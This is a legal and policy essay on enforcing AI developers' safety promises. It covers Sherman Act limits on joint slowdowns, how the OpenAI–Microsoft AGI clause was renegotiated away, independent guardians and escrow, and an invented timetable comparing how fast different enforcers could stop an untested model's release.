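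The plaintiffs in Buist v. Anthropic are suing under section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and seek an injunction and triple damages. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), they rely on public statements and press reports and have no leaked emails or secret witnesses. They treat Amodei's essay as the offer and Altman's response as the acceptance. Amodei wrote that certain safety talks would need a narrow waiver from competition law, and two days later Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for one. The plaintiffs present both remarks as evidence that the companies knew the risk.

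The companies can answer that agreeing with an essay is not a contract, and that nobody has named a date, a limit or a model that they promised to hold back. That may be a good defence against a Sherman Act claim, but the vaguer the agreement is, the harder it is to enforce the slowdown.

Safety does not automatically excuse an agreement between competitors either. In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was bad for safety. AI developers would have to argue that common tests make the market work better, for instance by helping customers trust the product. That argument suits a shared testing standard much better than a shared limit on how fast models may improve.

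An unlawful promise also cannot bind anyone. In Kaiser Steel v. Mullins (1982), a coal company refused to make payments it had promised to a union's benefit funds, arguing that the promise broke antitrust and labour law. The Supreme Court held that a judge had to consider that defence before ordering payment. A developer that wanted to leave a slowdown agreement could therefore ask a court to declare its own promise illegal.

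The companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, and Hanley and Rao call it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026). Their suspicion has some basis, since a joint slowdown would suit companies that are already ahead. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but thought agency guidance would help. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

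Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for safety coordination than the dispute over a waiver suggests. A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department would currently challenge a plan. The department can respond quickly, as in 2020, when it promised to answer requests about the Covid-19 pandemic within seven days. The letter does not stop private plaintiffs like those in *Buist* from suing. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act offers a defence against such suits, but only for agreements that the government sponsors for national defence and supervises.

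Without such protection, a developer faces less legal risk if it commits itself alone. Anthropic promised to admit evaluators whether or not other developers made the same promise, though Amodei hoped that governments would require it of them. A developer could sign the model clause above with a charity, and each rival could decide for itself whether to sign its own. The developers should not negotiate the terms with one another, because judges can infer an agreement between rivals from separate contracts with the same partner.

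### Can the parties simply change the deal?

The people who sign a contract can usually cancel it together. Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote in Beatty v. Guggenheim (1919), "Those who make a contract, may unmake it." This is a serious objection to pre-commitment, because the parties will want to change a promise exactly when it begins to cost them money.

Suppose skipping a test would save the developer $60 million and cost a customer $5 million. If the developer pays the customer $20 million to waive the test, the developer gains $40 million and the customer gains $15 million, but the public, which carries the risk, has no say. The rule against penalties makes no difference, since nobody has broken the contract.

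The contract between OpenAI and Microsoft had a clause of this kind. For years it limited Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology to the period before AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traced how the two companies changed it:

| Date | Terms |
|---|---|
| July 2019 | OpenAI will license "pre-AGI technologies" |
| 2023 agreement, reported in December 2024 | AGI means systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits |
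| October 2025 | An independent panel must verify any declaration of AGI |
| 27 February 2026 | The companies say the definition and process are unchanged |
| 27 April 2026 | Payments continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" |

Willison concludes that the AGI clause is no longer in effect. The independent panel lasted about six months, and the clause ended 59 days after OpenAI and Microsoft had said that nothing had changed. The companies had legitimate business reasons to drop it, since neither could plan around an event that nobody could define. But Not For Private Gain noted that the clause had also kept open the possibility that OpenAI would withhold AGI from commercial use for the public's benefit, and no member of the public could object when the companies ended it.

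The profit caps ended in a similar way, even though the nonprofit that gave them up had a duty to the public and two attorneys general were watching. The nonprofit and the company had almost the same directors, so the two sides of the bargain were hardly separate. Anyone whose consent the developer needs must therefore be independent in practice and must not profit from giving it.

Conservation easements come close to this. A landowner permanently gives up the right to build on a piece of land, and a charity holds the right to enforce the restriction. The restriction also binds later buyers, and it must be perpetual for the owner to get a federal tax deduction. If a court ends it, the charity must spend its share of any sale on conservation, so the owner cannot simply pay the charity's managers to ignore violations.

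A named guardian could take the charity's role in an AI contract, but only if the contract is carefully drafted. Under California's Civil Code, an outsider can enforce a contract made for its benefit only until the parties rescind it. The guardian should therefore sign as a party, as in the model clause, so that the other parties cannot cancel the contract without its consent.

The 90-day notice also helps, because an amendment takes longer than the 30-day wait a developer would be trying to avoid. The developer could start an amendment early, before it knows whether it will need one, but it would have to do so in public, and an attorney general or a journalist could ask why.

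| Design | Who must agree to a change | How it can still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Contract with a business partner | The partner | The developer pays for consent |
| Contract with an independent guardian | The guardian | The guardian runs out of money or wants to please the developer |
| Voting shares in a trust | The trustees, or a large majority of shareholders | Investors outvote the trustees |
| Agreement with an attorney general | The attorney general | A successor ends it quietly |
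| Consent judgment | The judge | The judge relaxes it because circumstances have changed |
| Bond that a statute requires | The legislature or regulator | Lobbying, or bonds that are too small |

The consent judgment and the statutory bond are the hardest to renegotiate, because the developer can't buy a judge's or a legislature's agreement with a share of the savings. They are also the most difficult to obtain, since a developer will rarely accept a consent judgment unless somebody has sued it, and no legislature has required a safety bond for AI. Of the designs a developer could adopt now, the independent guardian is the strongest.

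One argument against making promises too hard to change is that tests go out of date. OpenAI wrote its Charter in 2018, before ChatGPT existed, and a test that experts trusted then might be worthless now. A rigid contract could force a developer to run an outdated test instead of a better one. The remedy is to give the contract an end date, let a guardian approve better tests quickly, and require the 90-day notice only for changes that weaken the promise. When the parties disagree about whether a change weakens it, the emergency arbitrator could decide within a few days, before the release.

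## A worked timetable for one broken promise

This case is invented, but many of the durations in it are real. A developer has promised not to use any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, even inside the company, until an independent tester has reported on it. On day 0 its engineers start writing code with such a model, which no tester has seen. The developer plans to publish the weights on day 120, so T is 120.

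Every enforcer below wants the same order, which would keep the weights private until a tester has reported. In California an appeal would not automatically suspend that order, so O does not include an appeal. The order's drawback is that the engineers can keep using the untested model. The legal deadlines for suing run for years, so they do not affect this timetable.

### Five routes to the same order

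The brackets show where each figure comes from.

| Route | D | P | O | Order arrives | Against day 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor's or user's suit | 60 (guess) | 21 (guess) | 95 (Musk) | Day 176 | 56 days late |
| Attorney general's suit | 60 (guess) | 53 (Florida) | At least 68 (Florida) | Day 181 or later | At least 61 days late |
| Statutory notice and wait | −30 (merger law) | 53 (Florida) | At least 68 (Florida) | Day 91 or later | At most 29 days to spare |
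| Contract with emergency arbitration | 3 (contract term) | 7 (guess) | 24 (arbitration rules, Yahoo case) | Day 34 | 86 days to spare |
| Escrow with automatic release | 3 (contract term) | 11 (guess) | 95 (Musk) | Day 109 | 11 days to spare |

The most important guess in this timetable is that the authorities learn of the skipped test on day 60. They heard of the Hugging Face attack within 8 days and of the Medicare incident after 83. A skipped test has no victim to report it, so it will probably come out slowly, through an employee.

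The donor's 21 days of preparation are a guess, carried over from the earlier invented case. The 95 days are how long Musk waited for a ruling on his request. They make this route look better than it is, because Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused the request. She called the relief he wanted "extraordinary and rarely granted", according to Courthouse News' *No injunction for Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (2025). All five rows assume that the enforcer wins.

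The attorney general hears from the same employee on the same day. Fabbro (2026), in *Florida AG Says Launched An Investigation Into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, reported the start of Florida's inquiry on 9 April, 53 days before the state sued. By 5 December, Florida had waited 68 days for a ruling on its motion, so the wait was at least 68 days. If the developer also moved the case to federal court and the state needed 101 days to get it back to state court, as Florida did, the order would arrive on day 282.

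An attorney general with a case already open can move much faster. Florida's motion cited a two-day-old Axios report, as Walker and Lotz noted, though the state must have written most of the motion before the report came out. Even with a P of two days, the order in the invented case would arrive on day 130, ten days late.

The notice-and-wait row applies the 30-day waiting period of merger control to internal use. The developer files a notice on day −30 in which it admits that it has no test report, waits out the 30 days and starts using the model anyway. The regulator is as slow as Florida's attorney general and faces an equally slow court, but it succeeds because it starts 90 days earlier. Even with Musk's 95 days in place of Florida's 68, the order would come on day 118. Under a stricter law, the 30 days would not start until the developer attached the report, so the model would stay out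 of use without a court order.

The arbitration contract extends the earlier model clause to internal use. The tester's report must reach the escrow agent within three days of first use. If it doesn't, the agent tells the guardian, a charity. Allowing the charity seven days to prepare is a guess, but a reasonable one, since it only has to prove that a document does not exist. The next 24 days consist of 17 for arbitration under the International Chamber of Commerce's rules and about seven for a judge to confirm the decision, as in Microsoft's dispute with Yahoo.

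The escrow contract has no arbitration clause, but it requires the agent to give the charity the developer's deposited activity logs one day after a missed deadline. The charity receives the logs on day 4, but it still needs a judge to stop the developer from publishing the weights. Its preparation takes 11 days, one to get the logs and ten to write the motion. That is about half the donor's time, because the charity already has the evidence. Ordinary escrow terms would give the developer ten business days (14 calendar days) to object. That alone would delay the order from day 109 to day 122, two days after the weights are published.

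### Changing the dates

The next table shows how many days each route has to spare, with a minus sign if it comes too late. In the two "leak" columns, the developer files no notice and deposits nothing, so every enforcer depends on the same leak, and the weights still go out on day 120. The day 5 leak could be an employee calling a hotline. Day 90 is roughly when California's emergency services office would receive the next quarterly summary of risks from internal use, which might or might not reveal the omission. The last two columns keep the original discovery dates but change the publication date.

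| Route | Leak on day 5 | Leak on day 90 | Weights out on day 30 | Weights out on day 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor's or user's suit | −1 | −86 | −146 | 224 |
| Attorney general's suit | −6 | −91 | −151 | 219 |
| Statutory notice and wait | −6 | −91 | −61 | 309 |
| Contract with emergency arbitration | 84 | −1 | −4 | 366 |
| Escrow with automatic release | −1 | −86 | −79 | 291 |

Margins of a few days mean little when so many of the inputs are guesses, but the changes in rank are more informative. Notice and wait comes second when the developer files honestly and ties for last when it files nothing, because the regulator must then wait for a tip, like an ordinary attorney general. Escrow drops back to the level of a donor's suit when the agent has nothing to release, so those two columns give the charity the donor's 21 days of preparation. Arbitration stays first in every column because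 it has the shortest P and O.

If the weights are released on day 30, every route in the table fails, though the arbitration order arrives only four days late. Under the Stockholm Chamber of Commerce's rules, the arbitrator would take six days instead of 17, so the order would arrive on day 23, a week before the release. The stricter notice law would also work, since it keeps the weights private until the report exists.

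If the weights go out on day 400, all five routes are in time and speed stops being a reason to prefer one. The attorney general's suit ranks last in that column, but it may be the best choice, because a public enforcer often need not prove irreparable harm. Even 400 days would not be enough for a full trial, though. Bloomberg Law's *Musk-Altman Fight Over OpenAI Overhaul Set for March Trial* (2025) reported that Gonzalez Rogers put the case on her calendar for 16 March 2026, after pledging not to let it linger until 2027. That fast-tracked date was 377 days after she had refused the injunction. If a judge refused the donor's request on day 176 and set a trial at the same pace:

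176 + 377 = 553

The trial would open 153 days after publication.

### Early discovery or a faster court

In the timing condition, a ruling that comes 50 days sooner helps exactly as much as a discovery that comes 50 days sooner, so the condition alone gives no reason to work on discovery rather than on faster rulings.

One reason is how fast a court would have to be. A donor who hears on day 60 and files on day 81 needs a ruling in under 39 days. Toberoff and Parkkinen (2024), in *Plaintiffs’ Notice of Motion and Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*, set Musk's request down for a hearing on 7 January 2025, which was 39 days after the date of the motion. The judge heard it four weeks later than that and ruled a month after the hearing. Had she heard it on the first date and ruled on the spot, the same pace in the invented case would give:

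60 + 21 + 39 = 120

The order would arrive on the day the weights went out. With an alarm on day 3, the donor would be in time even if the court took as long as it really did:

3 + 21 + 95 = 119

Likewise, preparing faster helps only a donor who hears of the broken promise early enough. A donor who heard on day 5 and missed the deadline by a day could have met it by filing two days sooner, but one who heard on day 60 would be 35 days late even if she filed that afternoon.

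A drafter can write a three-day alarm into a contract, but nobody outside the court controls a judge's schedule. Even a fast court can't prevent irreversible harm if the breach is discovered too late. If the developer releases the weights on day 30 and a leak reveals the release on day 60, an immediate court order would still come 30 days too late.

This argument is weaker once discovery takes only three days, because the speed of the decision then matters more, as the difference between the two sets of arbitration rules shows. A faster court would also help people who have no contract, such as users and donors, while a contractual alarm helps only the person it notifies.

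### For an enforcer, starting on the day of discovery

1. Save dated copies of the promise, the evidence of the breach and the developer's public statements about testing. Otherwise the enforcer could end up arguing over the wrong version.
2. Write to the developer, ask when it will publish the weights, and ask for notice before it does. Allow three days for an answer. Without a date for T, an enforcer can prepare an excellent case for a day that has already passed.
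3. Enter the legal deadline in a calendar. An enforcer who is busy with an emergency motion can otherwise lose the underlying claim.
4. Pick the claimant with the clearest right to sue, such as a party to the contract, a director, or a donor with a written condition. A sympathetic claimant with a doubtful right could spend all 120 days arguing about standing.
5. Add up D, P and O for each route that claimant can use, and start every route that fits on the same day. Trying them in turn wastes the time that early discovery gained. An arbitrator who refused an order on day 34 would leave 86 days, and an attorney general who began only then would need at least 121.
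6. Send the attorney general the documents now, but do not plan on the office joining the case. A ruling of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) records that Musk's complaint listed Rob Bonta, the attorney general, as a defendant because he had not yet responded to the plaintiffs' efforts to join him as a plaintiff.
7. File the request for an interim order together with the complaint. Musk let 116 days pass between the two. Florida let 119 pass, mostly because of the dispute over which court should hear the case.
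8. Ask for one specific thing. At the February 2025 hearing Gonzalez Rogers criticised Musk's filings as vague and broad, according to Law360's *OpenAI Judge Rips Musk's 'Broad' Bid To Block For-Profit* (2025).
9. In a state court, leave federal statutes out of the complaint unless the claim depends on them. Breckenridge reported that OpenAI justified its move to federal court by pointing to the complaint's references to the federal children's privacy law, although Florida had disclaimed any federal claim.
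10. If the judge offers an early trial in place of an order, ask the developer to promise in court that it will not publish before the verdict. Otherwise the developer can finish the breach before the trial starts, as in Musk's case.

### For someone drafting a commitment

1. Define the covered models by a number, such as training operations, and include any model derived from one. Otherwise the developer can call a new system an update and say that the promise never applied to it.
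2. State that the promise covers use inside the company. Otherwise it misses an escape like the one in July.
3. Make the first use wait for a document, the tester's signed report, so that nobody has to argue about whether a risk is acceptable.
4. Require a deposit within three days of first use, and have the agent report any deposit that is missing. Also have an officer of the company sign a monthly list of every covered model in use. Without the list, a developer that deposits nothing sets off no alarm. With it, hiding a model takes a false signed statement, which is much riskier for the person who signs.
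5. Have the enforcer sign as a party, and require its consent to any change. This avoids both a fight over standing and a quiet cancellation.
6. Let the agent release the records without an objection period. In the invented case, the usual one turned 11 days to spare into two days late.
7. Name an arbitration body whose emergency arbitrators have a fixed time to decide, and keep the right to go straight to a judge. Under rules with no time limit, nobody can calculate O in advance.
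8. Set the notice period for irreversible steps by adding up P and O, because a round number may give the enforcer time to read the notice and no time to act on it. With the arbitration figures above, P + O is 7 + 24 = 31, so the contract needs at least 32 days. Stockholm's rules bring the sum down to 20, and 21 days, the notice OpenAI agreed to give California, would leave one day to spare. An enforcer who had to rely on a court as slow as Musk's would need 117.
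9. Do the whole sum again on the assumption that the developer hides the breach for 90 days. If no route survives, the contract depends on the developer's honesty, and the drafter should add a source the developer does not control, such as a cloud provider's records of large training runs.
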